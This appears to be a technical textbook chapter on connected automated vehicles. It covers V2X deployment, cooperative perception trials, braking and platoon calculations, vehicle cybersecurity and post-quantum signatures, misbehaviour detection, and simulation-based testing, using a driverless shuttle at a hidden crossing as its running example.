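The United States has a national plan for nationwide V2X by 2036, but its roll-out is slower. Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* quotes a consultant who doubts that carmakers will take part. USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* includes a target of five V2X uses operating in all 50 states. RCR Wireless News' *DoT releases national V2X plan* describes federal rules that would phase out DSRC over two years, and a $19.6 million grant for 750 physical and virtual roadside units in and around Phoenix. Those units would serve only about 400 vehicles, mostly in transit, emergency and freight fleets.

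Europe started with ITS-G5, which Volkswagen has fitted to some of its cars since 2019. European policy has since become technology-neutral, and Audi, Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Volkswagen have chosen C-V2X for future development, 范 reports. During the transition, roadside units may need both radios to reach old and new cars. South Korea's science ministry is promoting a move to 5G-V2X after slow progress with connected roads, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야*.

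### A camera at the hidden crossing

Suppose a roadside camera at the shuttle's hidden crossing detects a pedestrian 2 s before the shuttle's own sensors can. The shuttle travels 13.9 × 2 = 28 m in that time, so it is about 43 m from the person at detection instead of 15 m. A message delay of 0.2 s reduces this gain by 2.8 m.

The person may simply be waiting, so an emergency stop would often be unnecessary. The shuttle can instead brake at 2 m/s² in response to the message and brake at 6 m/s² only after its own sensors detect the person stepping out:

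| Time since the camera detected the person | Event | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | The message arrives | 2.8 m |
| 0.7 s | Gentle braking begins | 9.7 m |
| 2.0 s | The person steps out, and the shuttle's sensors can detect them | 26 m |
| 2.5 s | Emergency braking begins at 10.3 m/s | 32 m |
| 4.2 s | The shuttle stops | 40 m |

With the message, the shuttle stops about 2 m short of the person. Without it, the shuttle would hit them at about 35 km/h. On a wet road, the message reduces the impact speed from 41 km/h to 14 km/h.

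Delay also makes the reported positions of moving objects out of date. During a 0.2 s delay, a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s moves 1 m, which may be enough to take them from the cycle lane into the shuttle's path. If the message includes the cyclist's speed and the time of measurement, the shuttle can estimate where the cyclist is now. This estimate will be wrong if the cyclist has turned in the meantime, or if the clocks in the camera and the shuttle are not synchronised.

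### Cooperative perception on real roads

Cooperative perception combines data from the sensors of several vehicles or roadside units. In *CoInfra*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it at a roundabout at the University of Waterloo in Canada, using an automated shuttle and eight sensor stations on roadside light poles. They counted how often every relevant road user was observable, meaning at least 10 lidar points on a person or cyclist and at least 30 on a vehicle.

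| Road users, with the shuttle in the roundabout | All observable with onboard lidar | All observable with roadside lidar added |
|---|---|---|
| People and cyclists waiting to cross | 33% of frames | 86% |
| People and cyclists crossing | 76% | nearly 100% |
| Vehicles entering | 46% | 100% |

The gain was small while the shuttle was approaching the roundabout, because its own lidar already covered the relevant road users in at least 96% of frames. Roadside sensors are therefore most useful where views are blocked. When the researchers counted all people and cyclists within 30 m, including those seen on the approach, the share of complete frames rose from 43% to only 77%.

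These figures come from clear weather and show what the lidar could measure, not whether the shuttle drove more safely. They also assume that the shuttle can combine all the lidar points, while the live system sends only lists of detected objects, which are small enough for the mobile network. Messages of 1–2 kilobytes took 24 ms on average to reach the server, and none were lost. Pairs of compressed camera images took 2.2 s, and 64% of them never arrived. Processing at each station added about 52 ms, and sending the result from the server to the shuttle took additional time.

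Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, found much larger losses when vehicles shared more detailed data over direct C-V2X. They recorded three cars and a roadside lidar at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks in California, together with the speed and reliability of the radio links. The table gives detection scores for cars, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when all four shared data:

| Method | Data per frame | Time to send | Score with an unlimited network | Score with the measured link |
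|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12 s | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |

A single car scored at most 0.24 with the study's basic detectors, so V2VNet lost its entire advantage on the real link. Adding more partners made V2VNet's performance worse, because they competed for the same radio channel and their data arrived even later. Even the gain from CoSDH may be overstated, since a stronger detector on a single car scored 0.38 or 0.56, depending on whether the score accounted for height.

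In another test, Wu and colleagues sent only the lidar points on known objects, so that the link could carry them. Delay and packet loss still lowered accuracy. For a vehicle that must brake within half a second, a short, timely list of objects is more useful than detailed sensor data that arrives late.

The effect of packet loss depends on how often updates are sent. Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, simulated a roadside service that compares its own map of traffic with the objects a vehicle has reported. The service sends the vehicle only the unreported objects that could lead to a collision, and the vehicle itself decides whether to brake. With ten updates a second, most of the benefit remained even when 80% of messages were lost, but with one update a second, the same loss removed most of the benefit at 100–120 km/h.

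The difference arises because losing every message is less likely when more are sent. If each message has an 80% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all of them over 2 s is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, at ten messages a second. At one message a second, it is 0.8², or 64%. This assumes that losses are independent, as they were in the simulation. On the road they may not be, since a lorry that blocks the antenna could stop 20 messages in a row.

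Position errors cause a different problem: at the hidden crossing, an error of 1.5 m could make someone on the pavement appear to be in the shuttle's path. USDOT recommends an accuracy better than 1.5 m for safety functions that need to identify the lane. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) tested cooperative systems on 32 routes, including runs with delays and errors in position and heading, and found potential weaknesses in several key components.

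### What field trials have measured

The best evidence from everyday traffic concerns human drivers. From September 2020 to September 2021, a trial in Ipswich, Australia, equipped 355 cars owned by members of the public and installed 29 roadside stations, according to Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Ipswich Connected Vehicle Pilot (ICVP)*. iMOVE Australia's *IVCP Safety Evaluation* (2022) reports that drivers who received red-light warnings ran 22% fewer red lights than those who did not. Too few drivers encountered the road hazard warnings to show whether these worked.

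The Queensland Government's *Ipswich Connected Vehicle Pilot* estimates that crashes could fall by 20% if everyone on the road network had the technology. This figure is an extrapolation rather than a reduction observed in the trial.

An ADS has less to gain from red-light warnings, because it should not overlook a red light through inattention. It also has less to gain from the warnings that USDOT describes for bus drivers in Cleveland. Those warnings cut the drivers' reaction time to pedestrians from 1.6 s to 1.3 s, but the shuttle already reacts in 0.5 s. At the hidden crossing, the shuttle cannot see the pedestrian, so a trial of its V2X system would need to measure how much earlier it detects people and how often it brakes unnecessarily.

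### String stability in a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles in which each automatically follows the one ahead. If every follower slows slightly more than the vehicle in front, a light touch of the brakes at the front can become an emergency stop further back. A platoon is string stable if such disturbances do not grow:

|Γ(ω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency ω

Γ is the ratio of a follower's speed variation to that of the vehicle ahead.

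For a simple controller, this gives a minimum time gap. Suppose a follower calculates its acceleration by adding three terms: k times the error in its gap, c times the speed difference, and f times the acceleration reported by the vehicle ahead. If it aims for a time gap of h and carries out its commands instantly, the platoon is string stable when:

k × h² + 2 × c × h ≥ 2 × (1 − f)

With k = 0.2 per s² and c = 0.5 per s, vehicles that share no acceleration data (f = 0) need a gap of at least 1.53 s, or 38 m at 90 km/h. If they use 80% of the reported acceleration (f = 0.8), the minimum falls to 0.37 s, or 9 m. The message helps because the follower can respond to braking before speed and distance change much. Real engines and brakes lag, so practical gaps must be longer.

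If the same vehicles followed one another at 1.0 s without messages, each could amplify a slow variation in speed by up to 6%. At 6% per vehicle, a variation of 1 m/s at the front would grow to 1.8 m/s at the tenth follower.

String stability does not ensure that the vehicles can stop safely. If the link fails in a platoon travelling at 25 m/s with 9 m gaps, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a follower that brakes equally hard 0.5 s later needs a gap of 12.5 m. It therefore hits the leader at a relative speed of about 14 km/h. If the follower can brake at only 7 m/s², it needs a gap of 18 m.

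An 18 m gap would therefore keep this pair safe without the link and still be less than half of 38 m. After a link failure, disturbances could grow along the platoon until the vehicles widened their gaps, but each vehicle would have enough room to stop.

### Should messages only make a vehicle more cautious?

A common design rule is that the vehicle must stay safe without the link and may use messages only to become more cautious. The main reason is that a false "all clear" is much more dangerous than a missing warning. Suppose the roadside camera misses one in 1,000 hidden pedestrians, and the shuttle passes the vans at 50 km/h whenever the camera reports nobody. The shuttle would then fail in one in 1,000 situations with a hidden pedestrian, which is 4,000 times its limit of 2.5 in 10 million. A forged "all clear" could cause the same failure.

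Under this rule, the shuttle must be safe without the link, so it has to slow to 22 km/h at the vans even when the camera shows an empty crossing. If it holds that speed for 40 m, it loses about 7 s each time, including the time lost braking and accelerating.

The camera would still improve safety at 22 km/h. With only its own sensors, the shuttle is not guaranteed to stop in time for a child who runs out at 4 m/s. If the camera detects the child 2 s earlier than the shuttle's sensors do, the child reaches the shuttle's path 2.5 s after the camera's detection. With a 0.2 s message delay, the shuttle can stop before the child arrives, in 1.7 s on a dry road or 2.2 s on a wet one.

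Slowing down is not always safer. *VAST* (2026) simulated a junction with poor visibility where another vehicle ignored the signal. V2X data cut the share of runs with a collision from 78% to 40%. But in several runs, the automated vehicle slowed for a distant vehicle reported by V2X, and a nearer vehicle then failed to yield and drove into its path from the side. The planner should therefore treat a trajectory as more cautious only if it lowers the risk of collision along the whole planned path, and it has to check slower trajectories against nearby road users as thoroughly as faster ones.

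False warnings also do harm. If ten shuttles each pass the crossing 100 times a day and the camera raises a false alarm on 1% of passes, the fleet gets ten false alarms a day. Gentle braking limits the harm, as it does with the onboard supervisor's false alarms. An unconfirmed message should therefore trigger only gentle braking, unless that would not stop the shuttle in time, as with the running child.

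Low adoption limits the benefits further. Two vehicles can exchange messages only if both have compatible radios. If 4% of all cars had one, both cars would be equipped in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of random encounters, or about one in 600. A roadside camera avoids this problem because the pedestrian needs no equipment and only the shuttle needs a radio. According to USDOT, a roadside radio and an upgraded signal controller cost roughly $4,000 to $26,000 per junction in 2020 prices, including installation but not cameras. That expense is easier to justify for a shuttle that passes the same crossing all day than for a car that may pass it only once.

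Such a manufacturer could propose an exception to the rule that makes the roadside camera part of the ADS and lets the shuttle keep driving at 50 km/h while it receives fresh reports of an empty crossing. The manufacturer would then need evidence that the camera's miss rate is within the shuttle's limit. At the Waterloo roundabout, onboard and roadside lidar together made all nearby people and cyclists observable in only 77% of frames. On that evidence, the shuttle should slow down at the vans even when the camera reports an empty crossing.

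## Securing the vehicle and its connections

If V2X messages can only make the example shuttle more cautious, a forged "all clear" at the hidden crossing does little harm. But this rule does not protect the shuttle's sensors, internal network, software updates or link to the control room, and an attack through any of these could cause a collision.

Attacks also do not fit into the shuttle's risk budget, because engineers cannot estimate how often they will happen in the way they can estimate how often low sun will blind a camera. An attacker can wait for the moment when a false measurement does the most damage, then repeat the attack on every vehicle with the same weakness. Engineers therefore rate attacks by how hard they would be to carry out rather than by how often they will happen.

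### Five routes to a safety failure

| Route | What goes wrong | Possible effect on the shuttle | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | False light, images or satellite signals distort a measurement | It brakes for nothing or misjudges its position | Comparing different kinds of sensor; rejecting physically impossible data |
| V2X messages | A sender reports something untrue | It brakes needlessly or expects an empty crossing | Signatures, content checks, limits on what a message can trigger |
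| In-vehicle network | A compromised device sends false commands or blocks real ones | It brakes or steers when the driving stack gave no such command | Separate networks, authenticated commands, a supervisor with its own connection to the brakes |
| Software updates | The vehicle installs altered software | The whole fleet acquires the same fault | Signed updates, gradual release, a way back to the previous version |
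| Remote-operations link | An intruder poses as remote staff | It receives wrong answers, or many shuttles stop at once | Strong identity checks, few permitted commands, onboard checks of each one |

In 2015, two Americans took over a Jeep's engine and brakes through the mobile phone network and stopped it on a highway (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Integrated safety and security enhancement of connected automated vehicles using DHR architecture*). The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker can also disrupt a fleet without accessing the vehicles' software. In September 2022, false orders placed with Yandex Taxi sent human-driven cars to the same Moscow avenue and caused a two-hour traffic jam. A driverless fleet would need a limit on how many vehicles its dispatch software can send to one street.

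Attackers can fool a vehicle's sensors without access to its computers. A projected image can look like a pedestrian to a camera, and outside laser light can add false points to a lidar scan. Software can check for contradictions, such as laser pulses that seem to pass through a solid car. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested two such detectors on lidar data that another vehicle had fabricated. The first, which checks for pulses passing through objects, caught 78% of the attacks with 4% false alarms, but only 64% with 15% false alarms against attacks adapted to evade it. The second, which compares the objects detected by camera and lidar, caught about 80% with 26% false alarms.

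Using systems with different designs can help protect against attacks as well as faults. Li and colleagues fitted an automated minibus with three driver-assistance systems built on different hardware. A separate computer follows the majority and can replace a system that disagrees with a fourth one. They assume that the probability of two sufficiently different systems failing because of the same flaw is at most 1 in 10,000. That figure is of little use against an attacker, who can search for a flaw the systems share. All three systems used cameras, so one false image might mislead the majority. The computer that compares the systems is also a target.

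If one signing key can authorise new software for both the shuttle's driving stack and its onboard supervisor, the theft of that key is a common-cause failure, because it exposes both to attack. The manufacturer should use separate keys, held by different people, and update the supervisor rarely.

### A threat analysis for one function

ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, describes how to analyse such threats. The example here is the shuttle's use of collective perception messages from the roadside camera at the hidden crossing.

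Engineers first name the asset, here the accuracy and timely arrival of those reports. They describe the damage that would result if an attacker compromised it, and rate that damage from negligible to severe. Next they work out how an attacker could do this and rate the feasibility from very low to high. They can judge feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack would require. Each company chooses its own table for combining damage and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

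Suppose an early design lets the shuttle pass the vans at 50 km/h when the camera reports nobody, and makes it brake hard for anyone the camera reports:

| Threat | Damage | Rating of damage | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false report of an empty crossing | The shuttle hits a person at 50 km/h | Severe | Medium | 4 |
| A report of a person who does not exist | A hard stop injures a standing passenger | Major | Medium | 3 |
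| Radio interference blocks the reports | The shuttle slows down and loses time | Moderate | High | 3 |

The feasibility of the two false reports is medium because the attacker needs control of a device that already has a valid certificate.

The manufacturer can then avoid a risk by removing the function that creates it, reduce the risk, share it with another company, or retain it. If the shuttle always slows to 22 km/h at the vans, a false report of an empty crossing does no more harm than a missing report, and its risk falls to 1. If an unconfirmed report triggers only gentle braking, the risk from a false report of a person falls to 2. The manufacturer might retain the risk of interference, because interference would only slow the trip.

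An attacker could still exploit the shuttle's need to brake hard when it receives a report of a running child. If an attacker faked such a report on all 1,000 daily passes of a ten-shuttle fleet, the shuttles would make 1,000 hard stops a day. If one in 10,000 of these stops seriously injured a passenger, a serious injury would occur about every ten days. The shuttle should therefore accept this kind of report only from the camera at the crossing, and stop braking hard for it if the reported children repeatedly fail to appear.

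The ratings can become outdated even if nothing in the shuttle changes. If someone published a working attack on that model of camera, the feasibility would rise to high and the first risk in the early design would rise to 5.

### UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) makes this kind of analysis a condition of approval. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, the counterpart of the safety management system in No. 185, and must renew the certificate at least every three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment that includes interactions with external systems, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.

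The manufacturer's duties continue after sale. It must monitor vehicles on the road for attacks, keep data that investigators can analyse, and deal with new vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", a term the regulation does not define.

According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne, UN Regulation No. 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. Manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet it.

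UN Regulation No. 156 similarly requires manufacturers to have a certified software update management system, protect updates against tampering, and record which software each vehicle type runs. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may first need to have the approval extended. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous software version or enter a safe state.

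The rules are weaker where responsibility is divided. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under UN Regulation No. 155 and that they must pass security requirements on to suppliers. A city that owns the camera at the crossing is not a supplier. The shuttle's manufacturer must assess the camera as an external system, but may have no contract obliging the city to repair it.

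Responsibility is also unclear late in a vehicle's life. Under UN Regulation No. 155, the post-production phase lasts until no vehicle of the type remains in operation. A paper catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs contains a question for the UN working group about the legal basis on which responsibilities can extend beyond the end of production.

UN Regulation No. 155 reduces the risk of manufacturers choosing a lenient approval authority. Each authority must tell the others its assessment methods and minimum performance levels before it grants its first approval. The other authorities can comment, and their UN working group settles any disagreement.

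### What a signature proves

The sender of a V2X message calculates a signature from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, which comes in a certificate issued by a certificate authority. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the American standard, IEEE 1609.2, the receiver can confirm that the message comes from the certificate's holder, that this sender may send messages of this type, and that nobody has changed the message since it was signed. The sender cannot later deny having signed it. The authority can restrict a certificate to a region and a period, so the certificate of the camera at the crossing need not be valid anywhere else.

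A car broadcasts its position up to ten times a second, so it could be tracked if it always used the same certificate. Cars therefore hold a pool of pseudonym certificates, which do not reveal the owner, and regularly switch between them.

When the authority learns that an attacker controls a car, it can put the car's certificates on a revocation list. Receivers reject the car's messages only once they have the new list. The authority can instead stop issuing certificates to the car and wait for the old ones to expire. If that takes a week, the car can still send six million messages with valid signatures.

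A valid signature does not guarantee that a message is true, even when the car's owner is honest. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker in control of a car can falsify data before the car signs them. A car can also sign incorrect measurements from a camera that has been knocked out of position.

### Checking the content of messages

Misbehaviour detection looks for false content in correctly signed messages. Some checks need only the message itself, such as one that flags a pedestrian reported moving at 20 m/s as either an error or a falsification. Plausibility checks against the shuttle's own sensors are stronger. If a message reports a person where the lidar detects empty road, the shuttle can reject it. The sensors cannot make that check behind the parked vans, where the shuttle most needs the message, so it has to compare reports from several senders.

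A 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, later presented at the USENIX Security conference, tested attacks that fabricate shared lidar data and showed a possible defence. In simulation, more than 86% of the attacks succeeded in hiding real objects or adding false ones. When the researchers replayed recordings from a test track to Baidu's Apollo driving software, it stopped for a car that did not exist and, in another scene, collided with one that the attack had hidden.

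In one defence against false data in shared perception, each vehicle shares a map that marks the road as free, occupied or unknown. The method raises an alarm when an object is reported in a place that another vehicle marks as free, or when the combined perception reports no object in a place marked as occupied. It detected 91.5% of attacks with under 3% false alarms, though the false-alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians. It needs at least one uncompromised vehicle with a view of the disputed place. In the test-track scenes, the alarm came at least 1.5 s before a collision or hard stop. At 50 km/h the shuttle covers 21 m in 1.5 s but needs 23 m to stop.

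Later work addresses more selective attacks, in which a sender reports nearly everything correctly but lies about one object. A single trust score per sender hides that lie among the correct reports. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore keep a separate score for each suspicious object, judge the sender without using its own reports as evidence, and let the lowest score limit trust in that sender. An older method that averages over objects caught 97% of senders that hid one object, but also flagged 14.5% of honest senders. It caught only 11% of senders that invented an object.

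*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies attacks that shift a real car's reported position by at most half a metre at a time. In a driving simulator, these shifts caused unnecessary braking on 9 of 12 clear roads, and existing defences detected fewer than 13% of them. The paper's own defence checks the shared data around the few objects that matter for the next manoeuvre.

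| Defence | Attack in the test | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Hidden or invented objects | 91.5% | Under 3% |
| Liu and colleagues | One hidden object | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | One invented object | 100% | 5.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Small shifts, simulated data | 58–84% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Small shifts, real-world data | 49–53% | 5% |

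The table does not rank the defences because the attacks differ. Only the results from Liu and colleagues concern lists of objects like those the shuttle receives. Their attacks lasted ten frames, and the method caught far fewer invented objects when the attack lasted seven. It may miss an attack of one or two frames. With only one honest observer, it may be unable to identify which of two conflicting senders is sending false data. The defence against small shifts needs the intermediate data of a shared perception model, which object lists do not contain. Shifts of half a metre would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary position errors.

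All these checks need something to compare a message with, usually the vehicle's own perception. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do not assume that this perception is trustworthy, since an attacker may have fooled the vehicle's lidar. They compare each new result with the last one that passed the check. Consecutive results normally overlap by about 80%, but rarely by more than 30% under attack. Their method restored detection precision to 79–87% of its level before the attack. It needs a correct first result and relies on sudden changes to detect an attack, so it could miss a slow drift.

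An alarm is weak evidence that a sender is malicious, because attackers are rare. Suppose one sender in 10,000 sends false information about a hidden object. With the rates from Liu and colleagues, a check of all 10,000 would probably flag that sender, but it would also flag about 350 honest ones. If an authority revoked certificates on the basis of an alarm alone, most of them would belong to honest vehicles. It should wait for repeated reports from independent receivers.

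### When a defence blocks a genuine warning

False alarms from a security check can also lead to deaths. If the check wrongly flags the camera 3.5% of the time and the shuttle then discards the camera's messages, the shuttle misses about one in 29 genuine warnings of a running child.

The shuttle can limit this harm by changing how strongly it responds. A warning from a distrusted camera would no longer trigger hard braking, but could still trigger gentle braking. In the running-child example, gentle braking slows the shuttle from 22 km/h to about 9 km/h by the time the child reaches its path. Without the warning, the shuttle would still be travelling at 22 km/h. An attacker could abuse this response to delay the shuttle, but that is an acceptable drawback.

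Passerone, Cancila and colleagues (2019) warned in *A Methodology for the Design of Safety-Compliant and Secure Communication* that security and privacy procedures can delay safety commands and so conflict with ISO 26262. For a platoon, they proposed completing the slow identity checks while the vehicles form up, then using quick temporary credentials.

Changing pseudonyms creates another conflict between privacy and safety. Some schemes make a car briefly stop transmitting so that observers cannot link its old and new certificates. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 m during a 3 s silence, and nearby vehicles receive no messages from it. The new certificate also makes the car look like a new sender, so receivers can no longer use its history to calculate a trust score. The camera at the crossing is fixed and can keep one identity without revealing anyone's movements, so the shuttle can build up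 a longer record of its reliability.

Li and colleagues note that a design flaw in an in-vehicle firewall or intrusion detector can interrupt the network it protects. The brake controller needs a safe response to this interruption too. If it cannot verify any commands, it should treat them as missing and follow its last verified trajectory to a stop.

### Cryptography that must last 20 years

Vehicles stay in use for about 15 years and roadside units for up to 20, according to Abrar and colleagues. A roadside unit installed in 2027 could therefore still be signing messages in 2047. Today's V2X messages carry signatures made with an elliptic-curve method called ECDSA, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge them. Post-quantum signatures should resist such a computer, but they are much larger.

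Abrar and colleagues checked three post-quantum signature schemes against the American profile for direct C-V2X messages, which allows at most 2,481 bytes per transmission. Only Falcon-512 fitted within that limit. In simulated traffic with a clear line of sight, it delivered the required 90% of messages only at the lowest of six traffic densities, while ECDSA did so at the three lowest. Without a clear line of sight, neither reached 90%.

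During the changeover, old and new equipment must be compatible. One solution is to sign each message with both methods, which makes it even larger. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) notes that messages signed with some combinations would have to be split across several transmissions. If each transmission has a 90% chance of arriving and losses are independent, a message split in two arrives complete only 81% of the time.

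On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms, so the effect on V2X signatures is unknown. A manufacturer can no longer simply assume that forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, and should work out what the shuttle would do if it received a message with a forged signature.

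Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that being able to swap algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. Cities buying roadside units will find that advice hard to follow, because Abrar and colleagues found no commercial unit with post-quantum signatures in its production software. Cities can still require spare memory and computing power, and security hardware that accepts new algorithms.

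For the shuttle, the signatures on software updates should come first, because a forged update could replace the software that limits what a false V2X message can do. A few thousand extra bytes also make no difference to updates, which arrive over the mobile network or a cable at the depot.

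## Prototyping and testing in simulation

Engineers must test how updated software drives, even when a valid signature shows who released it. They first run it in simulation on ordinary computers, where collisions can't injure anyone, then replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step.

### From recorded data to a real vehicle

In replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data into new software and compare its output with labels made by people. The recordings contain real glare, dirt and noise, so replay quickly shows whether the new version misses a pedestrian that the old one detected. However, the recording does not change when the software makes a different driving decision. Suppose the new version of the illustrative shuttle's software starts braking at 2 m/s² two seconds earlier than the old one. By the end of those two seconds, the shuttle would be 4 m further back and 4 m/s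 slower, but the recorded images would still show the view from its original position.

In closed-loop simulation, the software's commands move a simulated vehicle, and the movement changes what the simulated sensors measure next. Tests on fixed inputs lack this feedback. Engineers need both kinds of test because the two can identify different inputs as causes of failure, as they did in research cited in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026).

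| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded sensor data and the software under test | Missed or phantom objects, and changes between versions | Any consequence of the software's own actions |
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Bad decisions, and conflicts with other road users | Delays on the vehicle's computer, and real sensor faults |
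| Hardware in the loop | The software and the vehicle's computer or brake controller | Late messages, overload, and failed switches to a backup | Tyre grip, vibration and dirt |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole vehicle, on a closed site with simulated traffic | Real braking and steering behaviour | Whether the sensors would detect real people |

Software-in-the-loop testing can hide delay completely because many simulators pause while the software computes. If the planner takes 0.3 s longer on the shuttle's own computer, a shuttle moving at 50 km/h travels another 4.2 m before it starts to brake. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is the earliest stage at which engineers would notice this delay.

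Stage names such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" are imprecise. One vehicle-in-the-loop test may send a list of simulated pedestrians straight to the planner, while another sends synthetic images to the perception software. Only the second tests perception, and it still bypasses the camera lens. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore record separately how real each of six components is: the road and weather, other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's movement, and the control computer. Manufacturers' test reports should also record this for each component.

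### Building a research prototype

A typical prototype is a production car with drive-by-wire controls, which accept electronic commands for steering, acceleration and braking. Researchers add cameras, lidar, radar, a satellite receiver, motion sensors and a powerful computer. Middleware, the software that carries messages between programs, connects these parts. The open driving stack Autoware uses the widespread ROS 2 middleware, while Apollo, another open stack, has its own. Such a stack lets a small team study a new planner without also writing perception and localisation software.

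Van Kempen and colleagues describe UNICARagil, a German project in which eight universities and nine industrial partners built four driverless prototypes from scratch: a shuttle, a taxi, a private car and a delivery vehicle. Each software service sends its data with information about the data's quality, so a planner can distinguish reliable positions from doubtful ones. The project deliberately involved no carmaker or major supplier so that it could ignore existing industry designs. A successor project has brought in industrial partners and is working on compatibility with ROS 2.

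A prototype's emergency stop needs its own circuit to the brakes, because a button that sends a message through the driving computer fails when that computer freezes. The data logger needs a common clock for all sensors. If the camera's clock is 0.05 s behind the lidar's, the shuttle moves 0.7 m between two measurements logged as simultaneous, and engineers may mistake the recording error for a perception error.

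Several common shortcuts make a prototype look better than it is. A team may tune the software on the same streets where it later measures performance. It may run the software on a computer that would be too large, hot or expensive for a production vehicle. If it uses one satellite receiver both to steer the vehicle and to measure how accurately it steered, the receiver's errors never appear in the results. Teams also sometimes leave out runs in which the safety driver took over, although the software was often about to fail in those runs. Scale-model cars allow cheap physical experiments, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that success with them does not by itself carry over to full-size vehicles.

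### Turning a hazard into test cases

VVM (2023), a position paper from a German family of research projects called PEGASUS, describes scenario-based testing as common ground for research, standards and regulation. Engineers write each scenario at three levels of detail. For the shuttle's hidden crossing, they are:

- **Functional:** a person steps out from behind a parked van as the shuttle approaches.
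- **Logical:** the person appears 1–10 m ahead and moves at 0.5–5 m/s.
- **Concrete:** the person appears 6 m ahead and moves at 1.5 m/s.

Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator. A logical scenario can also include how often each parameter value occurs, which engineers need to estimate a failure rate.

Simulation scenarios come from recorded drives, crash reports, expert analysis and random generation, and each source has limitations. Recorded drives contain few dangerous moments. Crash reports mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers, and an ADS may make different ones. Experts tend to list hazards they already know. Random generation produces many situations that could never occur.

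Coverage measures how much of the ODD the tests include. If engineers combine four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and five kinds of pedestrian, they get 60 combinations, and testing 54 of them gives 90% coverage. But the six untested combinations could include some of the most dangerous cases, such as children in the rain at dusk.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as passing a test. A shuttle that misses a pedestrian by a few centimetres has avoided a collision, but a competent and careful driver would have left more room. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a type of study that aims to quantify competent driving by having expert assessors rate human drivers during trips.

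### A thousand runs at the hidden crossing

Suppose the shuttle passes the vans at 6 m/s (22 km/h), with 2 m between the vans and its path. Engineers vary three parameters, with ten values each:

- the distance at which the person appears, from 1 to 10 m in steps of 1 m
- the person's speed, from 0.5 to 5 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s
- the available braking, from 4.2 m/s² on a damp road to 6 m/s² on a dry one, in steps of 0.2 m/s²

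This gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 runs. The shuttle always brakes after 0.5 s, and the person stops once they are in its path. A run counts as a collision if the person gets there no later than the shuttle's front and the shuttle is still moving when it reaches them. With the braking formulas used earlier, the results are:

| Distance at which the person appears | Collisions in 100 runs |
|---|---|
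| 1–2 m | 0 |
| 3 m | 30 |
| 4 m | 50 |
| 5 m | 60 |
| 6 m | 64 |
| 7 m | 16 |
| 8–10 m | 0 |

At 1–2 m, the shuttle's front passes before even a running child can reach its path, and at 8 m or more the shuttle can always stop. The dangerous distances lie in between, so a team that tested only very short and long distances would find no problem.

A single simulation run near the edge of the dangerous region can be misleading. For example, a person appears 6 m ahead of the shuttle, walking at 1.5 m/s. If the shuttle brakes at 6 m/s², it stops just in time. At 5.8 m/s², it hits the person at 4 km/h. At 5.6 m/s², the simulator records no collision because the shuttle's front passes 0.04 s before the person arrives, but in reality the person would probably walk into its side. Engineers should therefore record how close each run came to a collision as well as whether one happened.

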